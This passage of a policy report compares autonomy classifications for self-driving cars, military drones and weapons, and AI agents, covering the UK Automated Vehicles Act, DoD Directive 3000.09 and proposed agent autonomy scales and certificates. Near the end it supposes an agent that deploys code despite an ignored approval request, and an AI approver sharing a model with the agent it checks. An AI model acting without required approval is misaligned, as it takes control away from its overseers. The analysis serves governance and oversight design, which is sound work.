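The Law Commissions also thought that Level 3 requires too much of people. The user must respond to the car's requests and must also react, without any request, to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. Even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts, and 612 people died in such incidents in the United States in 2019. Someone who has been reading is unlikely to do better. As the Commissions put it, "humans either pay attention or they do not". They concluded that a person who is allowed to look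 away should have to respond only to a clear and timely demand from the car.

The resulting test matches no SAE level:

| Feature | SAE level | Under the Law Commissions' test |
|---|---|---|
| Steers on the motorway while the driver watches the road | 2 | Not self-driving |
| Drives in traffic jams, but relies on the person to notice a burst tyre | 3 | Not self-driving |
| Drives in traffic jams, relies on the person only to answer its demands, and stops in lane if nobody does | 3, or arguably 4 | Can be self-driving, with someone in the driving seat |
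| Parks the car with nobody inside | 4 | Can be self-driving, with nobody in the driving seat |

### The self-driving test

To pass the test in the Act, a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, concludes that "hands off, eyes on" features should fail the test. A prototype taxi with a test driver watching the road can be Level 4 under the SAE standard, but under the Act it is not travelling autonomously.

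"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules, so a vehicle does not have to be perfect. The government judges the vehicle for particular places and circumstances, so the same car might qualify for motorways in dry weather but not for village roads.

The government must publish a statement of safety principles to decide what is acceptably safe. The Act requires it to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The government's consultation paper on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes holding vehicles to the same standard as such drivers. These drivers are safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed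 it, some because they wanted a higher one. The government answers that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that going beyond international rules would delay vehicles that could make roads safer.

"Careful and competent" is hard to measure too. The draft describes it with behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

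Examiners can test a car's behaviour before the car has driven the millions of miles needed for a reliable crash rate. But the government is assuming that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers, and software may fail in ways that people don't. The Act therefore also requires an annual report on how authorised vehicles perform on the road.

### What the government authorises

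An authorisation lists each self-driving feature of a vehicle, how to switch it on and off, and where and in what circumstances it may drive. It also gives each feature a mode, "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge", depending on whether someone must be in the car and able to take control. Like the MASS Code's table of functions, an authorisation describes a vehicle's features separately. If a car has several features, it must be possible to tell at any moment which one is on.

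Every authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test, and it must have a good reputation and sound finances. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can suspend the authorisation or order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate road users or pay a penalty.

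On a journey with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator, which can be the same company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, must detect and deal with problems. Its staff may help from a control room, for example by approving an unusual manoeuvre, but if they steer the vehicle from there, the Law Commissions consider it remotely driven. Once the relevant section is in force, it will be a crime to use a vehicle on the road without a person able to control it, unless it has an authorised self-driving feature and a licensed operator. If this crime causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

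### Who answers for a crash

Suppose a man is reading while an authorised user-in-charge feature drives his car in slow motorway traffic. The car approaches roadworks it can't handle and issues a "transition demand", which tells him to take over within a set time. The Act doesn't specify the time, but a UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, so suppose he has 10. At some point the car hits a maintenance van.

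If this happens before the demand, he is not guilty of careless or dangerous driving, and he had no duty to notice the van. The company answers to the government if a human who drove the same way would have committed an offence. The man still has a driver's other duties, so prosecutors can charge him if he is drunk or has no insurance, even if the car drives perfectly.

If the crash comes six seconds after the demand and he has not touched the controls, the result is the same, because the car must keep driving safely and legally for the full 10 seconds. If he takes the wheel after four seconds, he is the driver again. Even then, he commits no offence if the crash resulted from something the car did earlier, such as steering towards the van, and if he drove as well after taking over as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver.

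After 10 seconds he loses this protection, even if he never looked up, and the law treats him like a driver who reads at the wheel. An exception applies if the car fails to deal safely with his lack of response. The Law Commissions expected the car then to make at least a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. If it hits the van because it did not do what its authorisation required, he keeps his protection and the company is responsible for the failure.

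The timing also affects who has to prove what. The man must prove that he was the user-in-charge and that the 10 seconds had not run out, so he may depend on the car's records. If he instead argues that the car failed to stop safely, he needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The van's owner can be compensated without waiting for any of this. Under a 2018 Act, which the 2024 Act will amend, the car's insurer pays for damage the car causes while driving itself, even if no one has proved fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. If the feature had already switched off, the ordinary rules on negligent driving apply.

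The length of the transition period is the law's weak point. A user who hasn't responded by the end of it becomes responsible for the driving, which is fair only if the user had a real chance to take over. Drivers needed more than 10 seconds on average to take over in some of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. The Law Commissions found no single accepted figure and left companies to justify the time they allow. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and it requires a signal that users with disabilities can perceive.

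### One threshold and the cases near it

Under the Act, a feature is either self-driving or not, and the person's responsibility for the driving changes abruptly between the two. A law with several levels could reduce the person's duties gradually, from watching everything, to noticing major hazards, to doing nothing. The Law Commissions rejected the middle duty because they doubted that people could fulfil it.

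The Act still sorts features into three categories, one of which is features without authorisation. The Law Commissions compare the three to "assisted", "automated" and "autonomous" driving in a scheme written for insurers. But the government assigns the category after examining evidence, so a manufacturer can't change it by rewriting the owner's manual. The category applies only in the places and circumstances listed.

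The Law Commissions accept that automation is technically a continuum and that a very good driver assistance feature may look like a self-driving one. A company with such a feature could choose not to apply for authorisation, so that the driver remains responsible for crashes. The main incentive to apply is that only an authorised feature lets customers legally do something else while the car drives.

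The Act's limits on marketing strengthen this incentive. The government can reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and it will be a crime to use them in selling other vehicles to the public. The Law Commissions wanted "self-driving" reserved, which would make a name like "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" very hard to use for an unauthorised car. A separate offence covers any marketing likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself. Both offences carry up to two years in prison. A British prosecutor would usually need to show only that a company had used a reserved word, whereas California's regulator had to show that Tesla's product names were misleading.

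The definition is harder to apply to vehicles with remote staff. The Law Commissions first proposed that a vehicle could be self-driving even if someone in a control room was monitoring it. Many respondents objected that the vehicle would not qualify if someone inside it did the same monitoring. The Law Commissions then adopted one test for both cases, under which staff may respond when the vehicle requests help, but its safety must not depend on their monitoring. A control room where staff mostly answer requests but also glance at the live video would be a borderline case. Courts may have to decide how quickly someone must be ready to act for this to count as "immediate intervention".

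### Laws that do use levels

The United States has used SAE levels to collect crash data. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, and minor crashes as well for Levels 3 to 5. The order applied if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so companies still had to report a crash if the driver had just taken over.

Levels suit reporting requirements because a regulator can apply them to every new product without testing it first, and a mistake leads to a missing or unnecessary report rather than a wrongful conviction. Levels also include cars that people must supervise. The annual reports under the British Act will cover only authorised vehicles, so they would miss a system like Autopilot, whose crashes mostly raised questions about supervision.

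German law uses similar categories to set drivers' duties. Since 2017, drivers of "highly" or "fully" automated cars have been allowed to turn their attention away from the road, but they must remain ready to perceive what is happening. They must take over when the car signals them to, or when "obvious circumstances" show that they should. Examples raised during the legislative process included important road signs and bad weather. The category also affects liability, because the cap on what the vehicle's keeper must pay without proof of fault rises from €5 million to €10 million if such a feature causes death or injury.

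France relies on SAE more directly. The Law Commissions report that French rules for "partially automated" vehicles, defined in terms of Level 3, require the user to take over immediately to let an emergency vehicle pass. They criticise both countries' rules because a person who is reading may not see a road sign, and one who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. Lawmakers could end up making a list of what a car can't do and leaving those tasks to the user, whether or not a distracted person can do them.

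This is a good objection to making people criminally liable for missing a road sign, but it is less convincing for events that anyone in the car would notice. The Law Commissions accept that a user-in-charge should respond to a small fire inside the car, though they don't count this as part of driving.

None of these three laws needs all six levels. The American order separates Level 2 from everything above it, and the German rule on attention treats "highly" and "fully" automated cars alike. The levels mainly give these laws a ready-made vocabulary, which also makes it easier to compare laws across countries.

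### Progress by late 2026

The British government could not yet authorise any vehicle in late 2026, because the Act requires the safety principles to take effect first. The consultation on ten draft principles ran until 9 September, and CMS expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament it would receive the principles in 2027, subject to the consultation (Lightwood 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

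Some parts of the Act already apply, including permits for automated passenger services, which became available in May 2026. A pilot scheme also offers the first lawful way to run self-driving vehicles without a safety driver, as Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance* explains. An operator must get technical approval or a special order for the vehicle, have it listed as self-driving under the 2018 Act, and hold a permit if it carries passengers.

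In September the British company Wayve and Uber began offering rides in London that Leggett (2026) describes as autonomous in *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*. The word "autonomous" alone doesn't tell passengers whether to expect a safety driver. According to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits*, a permit can cover either a self-driving service or a trial with a safety driver.

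The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle rules that many countries share, has developed a broader regulation on automated driving systems. Manufacturers would have to submit a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), show that their test methods are sound, run a safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform in use. The regulation would require safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver", much like the British standard. In June 2026 the British government expected it to come into force in early 2027, if adopted. A car with international approval would still need the British government to authorise its features for British roads before it counted as self-driving in Britain.

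## The US defence advice to abandon levels of autonomy

In July 2012 a panel of experts told the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. Four months later the department adopted a policy that sorts weapons by how autonomous they are. The experts were concerned with how engineers design military robots, whereas the policy determines which weapons need senior officials' approval.

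The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. The board is a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. It wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy and thought that talk of levels was hindering this.

### What the board objected to

The board's task force reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the department had paid for and found them "not particularly helpful" for design. Its main complaint was that levels direct attention to the computer, when results depend on how well the computer and its operators work together.

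A vehicle can be at several levels of autonomy at once, because people may closely control some of the functions it is performing while leaving others to software. Describing it by level also wrongly suggests that it stays at one level for a whole mission.

The board blamed much of the trouble on a misreading of Sheridan's early scale, which it saw as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given time. The armed services had turned such levels into development roadmaps, with each level as a milestone. Engineers then built the functions required for a level and neglected others, such as displays that show operators whether the software is still following the mission's priorities. When something unexpected happened, the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff.

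The board also thought that levels made commanders more afraid of uncontrolled machines. In response, it argued that people supervise every system to some degree, and that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

The board relied on what it had seen of military programmes and on published research. It reported that it was not unusual for 170 people to support one drone combat air patrol. It also found that the Predator's data required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot, and that automating take-off and landing could have saved 30% of the aircraft's operating costs.

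These figures show that the systems were badly designed for their users, but not that levels were the cause. The board itself put much of the blame on the wars of the time, which had led the services to rush drones into use before working out how to operate and staff them. It did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't, which it would need to do to support its claim that levels led to worse designs. Its argument that one level can't describe a whole mission doesn't depend on that comparison.

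### One drone mission, seen three ways

The board proposed that designers examine a system from three "views" instead of using levels. Suppose an unarmed drone is searching a mountain road for a missing supply truck.

The first view concerns whose work the software is doing. The board distinguishes the operator, who handles the aircraft and its camera, from the team leader, who plans the mission and coordinates vehicles, and the commander, who assesses the wider situation. The second view follows the mission over time. Together they might give this table:

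| | Launch | Search | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's work | Software takes off | Software flies the route; operator studies the video | Software lands |
| Team leader's work | Software proposes a route; leader approves it | Leader changes the route by hand | Software sorts the images; leader reviews them |
| Commander's work | Commander assigns the drone | Commander decides whether to send a second drone | Commander decides whether to search again |

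During the search, the drone flies itself, but people do all the replanning. If cloud fills the valley, the team leader has to draw a new route in a hurry, so a designer might add software to help at that point. The board found that most existing autonomy was in vehicle control (the top row) and in the parts of a mission that go to plan.

The third view covers five trade-offs, in which adding autonomy can improve one aspect of a system and unintentionally worsen another:

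- Fitness (optimality against resilience): the software finds the fastest route for clear weather but copes badly with cloud.
- Plans (efficiency against thoroughness): it saves computing power by keeping to the road, and misses signs that the truck turned off.
- Impact (centralised against distributed control): with three drones, the leader can direct each one, which takes a lot of attention, or let them divide the road among themselves and risk losing track of what they have covered.
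- Perspectives (local against global views): a camera zoomed in on the roadside can read a number plate but misses smoke on the next ridge.
- Responsibility (short-term against long-term goals): an operator who is busy keeping the drone on course has little time to look for the truck.

This is much more useful to a designer than "level 6", but the five names are easy to confuse. The board itself swapped the descriptions of "impact" and "perspectives" in one list. The board offered the framework as a starting point for the department to refine.

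*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Department of Defense briefing for industry, repeated the recommendation to adopt the three views. But two years later CNA (2017), a defence research organisation, still listed the lack of a universally agreed framework for autonomy as a gap.

### The attempt to repair levels

Others had tried to improve levels instead of abandoning them. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) set out a scheme that engineers and officials had developed in workshops since 2003. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, sponsored the work.

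ALFUS scores a robot from 0 to 10 on three scales: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from humans. Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to show why three scales are needed, since it runs a whole cycle without help but isn't a highly autonomous robot. They use "autonomy level" only for the third scale and treat the other two as context. On the independence scale, 0 is remote control. At around 4, a person approves the robot's decisions and is involved 36% to 65% of the time. At 10, the robot needs almost no human interaction.

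To score a mission, evaluators break it into subtasks, score each subtask on several measures, and average the results. Even the averaging involves choices. In one example, Huang and colleagues combine scores of 6 and 8, giving the second a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

A standard weighted average would divide by the total weight, 2.2, and give 7.1. Their formula would turn two perfect scores of 10 into an 11. They also recognise that an average can hide a crucial weakness. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out complex tactics, however good its tactical software is, so they recommend using the lower score in such cases.

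Combining the three scales into one number makes the problem worse, as two hypothetical robots illustrate. The first drives the same loop around a depot fence in all weathers and calls a guard if it finds a hole. The second crawls through a collapsed building to look for survivors, while an operator chooses almost every movement.

| | Fence robot | Rubble robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 2 | 6 |
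| Environmental complexity | 5 | 8 |
| Human independence | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Both robots would be "level 5". A rule requiring a human monitor for every level 5 robot would change how the fence robot works, but would add nothing to the rubble robot, which already has an operator at the controls.

Weighting the scales doesn't solve this, because the choice of weights determines which robot ranks as more autonomous. The rubble robot scores higher (5.25 to 4.25) if mission complexity counts double, but the fence robot scores higher (5.75 to 4) if human independence counts double.

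Huang and colleagues list three very different sets of scores that each add up to 15 and leave open whether the total is a useful measure. Elsewhere they report a general consensus that a single number is over-simplified. The working group had also renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

ALFUS meets some of the board's objections if its three scores stay separate. It takes account of the environment, and evaluators can give different scores to different subtasks. But much of its third scale concerns how much time people spend helping the robot, which reveals little about what they do. The board's table would distinguish an operator who spends 40% of a mission confirming routine turns from one who spends 40% judging whether damaged walls will hold.

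The board's framework also sets no threshold, so an official with time to examine only five of fifty proposed systems could not use it to choose which five.

### The weapons that need senior approval

The weapons policy provides such a threshold. The Department of Defense first issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, and replaced it with a revised edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, describes the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as the first major update.

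The 2023 edition has two main categories, one of which contains a third:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its design lets operators step in and stop it.

The categories depend on a single function, selecting targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank them, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as a person chose the target. The person can choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

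An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces can use it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. For the others, the need for review also depends on the target, the purpose and the type of force:

| Invented example | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank the operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
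| Gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| Drone that finds and attacks enemy vehicles, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Jammer that picks out enemy drones by itself and blocks their radio links | Autonomous | No |

The gun and the attack drone are in the same category, but only the drone needs senior review. The gun is exempt because it defends people on the base and fires only at equipment.

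The search drone from the earlier example falls outside the directive however independent it is, because it is unarmed. The directive also excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so it would not cover an AI agent that attacks computer networks.

Lawfare says many people inside and outside the department wrongly believe that the categories amount to a ban. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), a later Defense Science Board study also stressed that the policy does not prohibit any lethal autonomous weapons and only makes their approval more rigorous.

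### Why categories work better here than in design

Officials use the directive's categories to decide which proposals to examine, not to tell engineers what to build. They then look at the actual weapon. For example, they check that it will stop or consult its operator if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. Crude categories do limited harm when used this way, although wrongly exempting a weapon from review is worse than reviewing one unnecessarily.

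The directive also avoids two of the problems that the board described. Its test concerns one function, so nobody has to average a weapon's autonomy in target selection with its autonomy in navigation. A weapon that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the review, so its developer can't avoid the review by citing the semi-autonomous mode. The officials must review a weapon again if a later version has substantially different software, targets or surroundings and the earlier approval no longer covers it.

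A rule for AI agents could follow this approach by requiring a review for any agent that can choose whom to pay without a person's approval, rather than for "level 4 agents".

The categories are weak because they depend on intended use. A missile that searches for a target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the tactics for using it make it likely to find only the targets the operator chose. If a crew fired the same missile into an area with many other vehicles, it might in effect select the target itself. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption, but this safeguard depends on their recognising when they are doing so. The directive requires the department to document why a weapon is exempt. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked.

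The exemption also gives developers a reason to keep a person in the selection step, even if that person does little more than click on what the software suggests. A category meant for administrators could therefore affect how systems are designed.

Like SAE's Level 2, the "operator-supervised" category also assigns a person a role without showing that they can perform it. The definition requires that operators be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. Yet the exemption for defending bases is for "time-critical or saturation attacks", when operators have the least time to think.

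The directive requires all weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These "levels" are not a scale, and the directive doesn't specify what is appropriate. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, noted that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained. The vagueness has some use, since intercepting a rocket with a gun doesn't leave time for the deliberation that a planned strike allows. But two reviewers could disagree about whether the same weapon meets the requirement, and the text gives them no way to settle it.

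### The directive in 2026

The directive's wording may soon change or may already have changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul. They Need an Update*). Tan was writing in July, so the deadline passed by late October. Tan argues that people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

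Congress may also put parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee included the existing review process in its June draft of the annual defence bill. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

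The committee's draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. An inspector could check for a stop control or a target log without first deciding how autonomous the weapon is.

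## Autonomy scales proposed for AI agents

Researchers have proposed several scales for the autonomy of AI agents, some based on the SAE levels. The scales have five or six numbered levels, usually ending in full autonomy, but one describes what the user does, another what the agent can do, and a third what the agent's owner allows. A fourth assigns liability for harm.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed an early scale, "Levels of AGI", to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the scheme as rating a system by the range of tasks it can do and by how well it does them compared with skilled adults. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is rated a "virtuoso" for skill but narrow in range. The scheme also covers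 autonomy, but these ratings measure ability. Later scales focus more on how people and agents share a task.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role:

- L1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
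- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent divide up the planning and the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for preferences and expert advice.
- L4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it can't continue alone, for example because it needs a password or a signature for a consequential action.
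- L5, observer: the user can read the agent's activity logs and switch it off, but has no other influence.

Their main example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. At L1 the user looks for reports while the agent suggests search terms. At L3 the agent drafts a research plan and revises it if the user objects. At L4 it shows the plan without inviting comments, and later asks the user to confirm the format of the report. At L5 it simply delivers the report.

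The example supports the paper's central claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. Since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before it acts, a regulator can require this without limiting what the agent is capable of. A scale based on the user's role should also age well, because L4 will mean the same thing for the next generation of models, whereas a threshold based on a benchmark score may be obsolete within months.

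### The SAE levels with three more ratings

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels into a scale from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy). In their scale, an agent's principal is the person or group it works for. At A.2 the agent can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for "critical determinations". At A.4 it can do everything independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others.

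In the adapted scale, an A.4 agent depends on a person when it reaches its limits, unlike an SAE Level 4 car, which makes it more like a Level 3 car. A legislature that applied the rules for Level 4 cars to A.4 agents could therefore free the user from a job that somebody has to do at that level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add three more ratings. Efficacy (E) combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity (GC) rises as an agent has to break a goal into more and harder parts. Generality (G) is the range of tasks it can handle. Together with autonomy these form a profile, which they illustrate with four systems, three of them now old:

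| Rating | Waymo robotaxi | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (A) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Efficacy (E) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Goal complexity (GC) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Generality (G) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy level, although AlphaGo can only play Go and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a web browser. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike. The full profile distinguishes them, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two levels higher on each of the other three ratings.

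The efficacy rating has a similar weakness, because it merges two measurements into one number. An agent with complete control of a simulated world and an agent with a minor effect on the physical world both score E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the ratings as rough guides and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

### Scales that companies apply to their own agents

The two-scale framework in *Separating Capability from Permission* comes from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. This rating caps the autonomy level, from A1 to A5, that they may allow it. They then choose a level within that cap at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

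ExxonMobil has applied this to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. The reviewers rated it C4 because it can pursue a goal like this through several steps. They limited it to A3, at which a person supervises, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but limited to A2, at which it may only give advice, because a wrong decision about equipment inside a well is hard to reverse.

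The lower end of the allowed scale is oddly ordered. An A1 agent carries out small tasks when a person calls on it, while an A2 agent only gives advice. An A1 agent that deletes a file on command has arguably done more than any A2 agent may do.

Liu and colleagues use Feng and colleagues' levels as one input to their risk score, counting L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. This counts autonomy twice, because it is also one of the twelve dimensions. In a guide for coding assistants, they expect an assistant that only completes lines of code to fall into the lowest of three risk tiers and one connected to a live system to fall into the highest. However, their worked example puts the line-completing assistant in the middle tier because it has session memory and may have access to confidential code.

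### A maintenance agent on three scales

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent reads fault reports from staff, edits the code and runs tests by itself. It waits for an engineer's approval before deploying the new version to the live service and before making any changes to the customer database.

| Step | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Adapted SAE levels (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Allowed autonomy (ExxonMobil) |
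|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | User not involved | Agent works independently | Nothing to reverse |
| Edit code | User not involved | Agent works independently | Reversible |
| Run tests | User not involved | Agent works independently | Reversible |
| Deploy | User approves | Agent needs a critical determination | Person approves |
| Change database | User approves | Agent needs a critical determination | Person approves |
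| Whole agent | L4 | A.3 | A3 |

On the first scale, the agent is L4 because the engineer approves two consequential actions but does not plan the repair or advise on it. A rater who looked only at the first three steps would take the agent for L5. One who looked only at deployment could take it for L1, because an L1 agent that suggests an action also waits for approval before carrying it out. L1 and L4 differ in how much of the job the agent does without the user, so a rater has to consider the whole job.

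On the second scale, A.3 fits best, since the agent does most of the work and relies on a person for the critical decisions. But the definitions describe what an agent "can" do. This agent could probably deploy code without help if the engineers let it, so a rater who takes "can" to mean ability might choose A.4. The rest of its profile is probably E.3, GC.4 and G.2. The efficacy rating is partly a guess, because a live customer database doesn't fit any of the three kinds of environment that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise. In a simulated environment, somebody can usually reset the system; in a mediated one, people turn the agent's outputs into real effects; and in a physical one, the agent handles tangible objects.

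The third scale suits the agent best. At A3, an agent's actions must be approved, be reversible, or come with some way of limiting the damage. *Separating Capability from Permission* counts a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible, since developers can restore the earlier version. The agent's capability level is probably C4, whose examples include advanced coding agents.

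A law that imposed a duty on "level 4 agents" would therefore cover this agent on the first scale but not on the other two. A conversion table wouldn't solve the problem, because the scales also rank arrangements in different orders. Suppose the shop drops the approvals and has an engineer watch the agent all day instead. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the agent moves down from A.3 to A.2, because a person now stays engaged and can take control. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the arrangement resembles L2 if the engineer can take over the agent's work, but is close to L5 if the engineer can only shut the agent down. A supervised agent can thus rank below or above a human-gated one, depending on the scale and the supervisor's controls.

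### Settings, access and harm

At L4, the user can specify before the work starts which actions need approval. One company might require approval only for changes to the database, while another using the same product might require it for every edit to the code. The second company's agent would have much less autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* still assigns levels to whole products, based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. It rates OpenAI's Operator, for instance, as an L2 agent.

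ExxonMobil assigns its allowed level to a particular deployment, which avoids this problem. Its data-repair system could also run at A2, recommending repairs for people to carry out, without any change to its capability rating. However, somebody has to update the level whenever the settings change.

The level may also stay the same when the danger changes. Suppose the shop's agent could at first only correct customers' addresses, and the engineers then allow it to delete whole accounts. It still asks for approval, so it is still L4 and A.3, but a mistaken approval could now do far more damage. Feng and colleagues deliberately leave this out of their autonomy levels, treating the range of tools an agent can use as part of its "agency". Their example of high autonomy and low agency is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. A regulator who saw only the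 autonomy level would worry more about the calculator agent than about the shop's agent.

Liu and colleagues score access, reversibility and "blast radius", the scale of the harm a failure could cause. But a public-facing service gets the top score for blast radius, which alone would put the shop's agent in the highest tier, whether or not it could delete accounts. Adding or removing approvals wouldn't change the tier either. The twelve separate scores would be much more useful to an inspector than the tier they produce.

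### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, its tools and the environment it works in. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company.

The developer of the shop's agent would submit a working copy and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at L4 and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as a database editor, the certificate would lapse until the issuer had reviewed the change, though a minor change might need only a quick review. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise the related problem of how much an agent can change before it becomes a different agent.

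Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to help engineers combine agents from different developers. A group of only L1 agents, for example, would get nothing done because each would be waiting for instructions.

One proposal for checking a developer's claim about an agent's autonomy level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a threshold T, it is rated L5. If not, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions (L4), then with one who also gives advice (L3), and so on, with more help each time. Its rating is the first level at which it reaches T.

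The same agent can be assigned different levels depending on T. Suppose the shop's agent fixes 70% of faults alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It is L5 if T is 65%, L4 if T is 80% and L3 if T is 90%.

A more serious problem is that the test partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate. An agent that never asks for permission and often makes mistakes would fail the first round, pass once somebody gave it advice, and receive a certificate for L3. In use, however, it would act without the advice. An agent that worked worse alone would therefore appear to be more closely supervised. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure only as a sketch, and an issuer could add a simpler test. For the shop's agent, the engineer could ignore a request for approval and see whether the agent deployed the code anyway.

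### When the approver is another AI

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another AI. If the shop adds a release-management agent that passes tickets to the maintenance agent and approves its deployments, the maintenance agent is still L4 because it still stops to ask for approval. But if the release-management agent operates at L5, no one at the shop sees a new version before customers do.

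The approver level therefore tells a regulator only that the agent waits for a decision from somewhere else. The approver could be another agent rather than a person, and it might not be independent. If both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same bug, and one misleading ticket could cause both to make mistakes.

An AI approver can still be useful. It can read every line of a long change at any hour, and even a simple program can refuse a database change when there is no backup. The autonomy level records none of this. The MASS Code also allows software to supervise a ship's functions, but the ship's record has a column for who or what the supervisor is. An autonomy certificate could include the same information.

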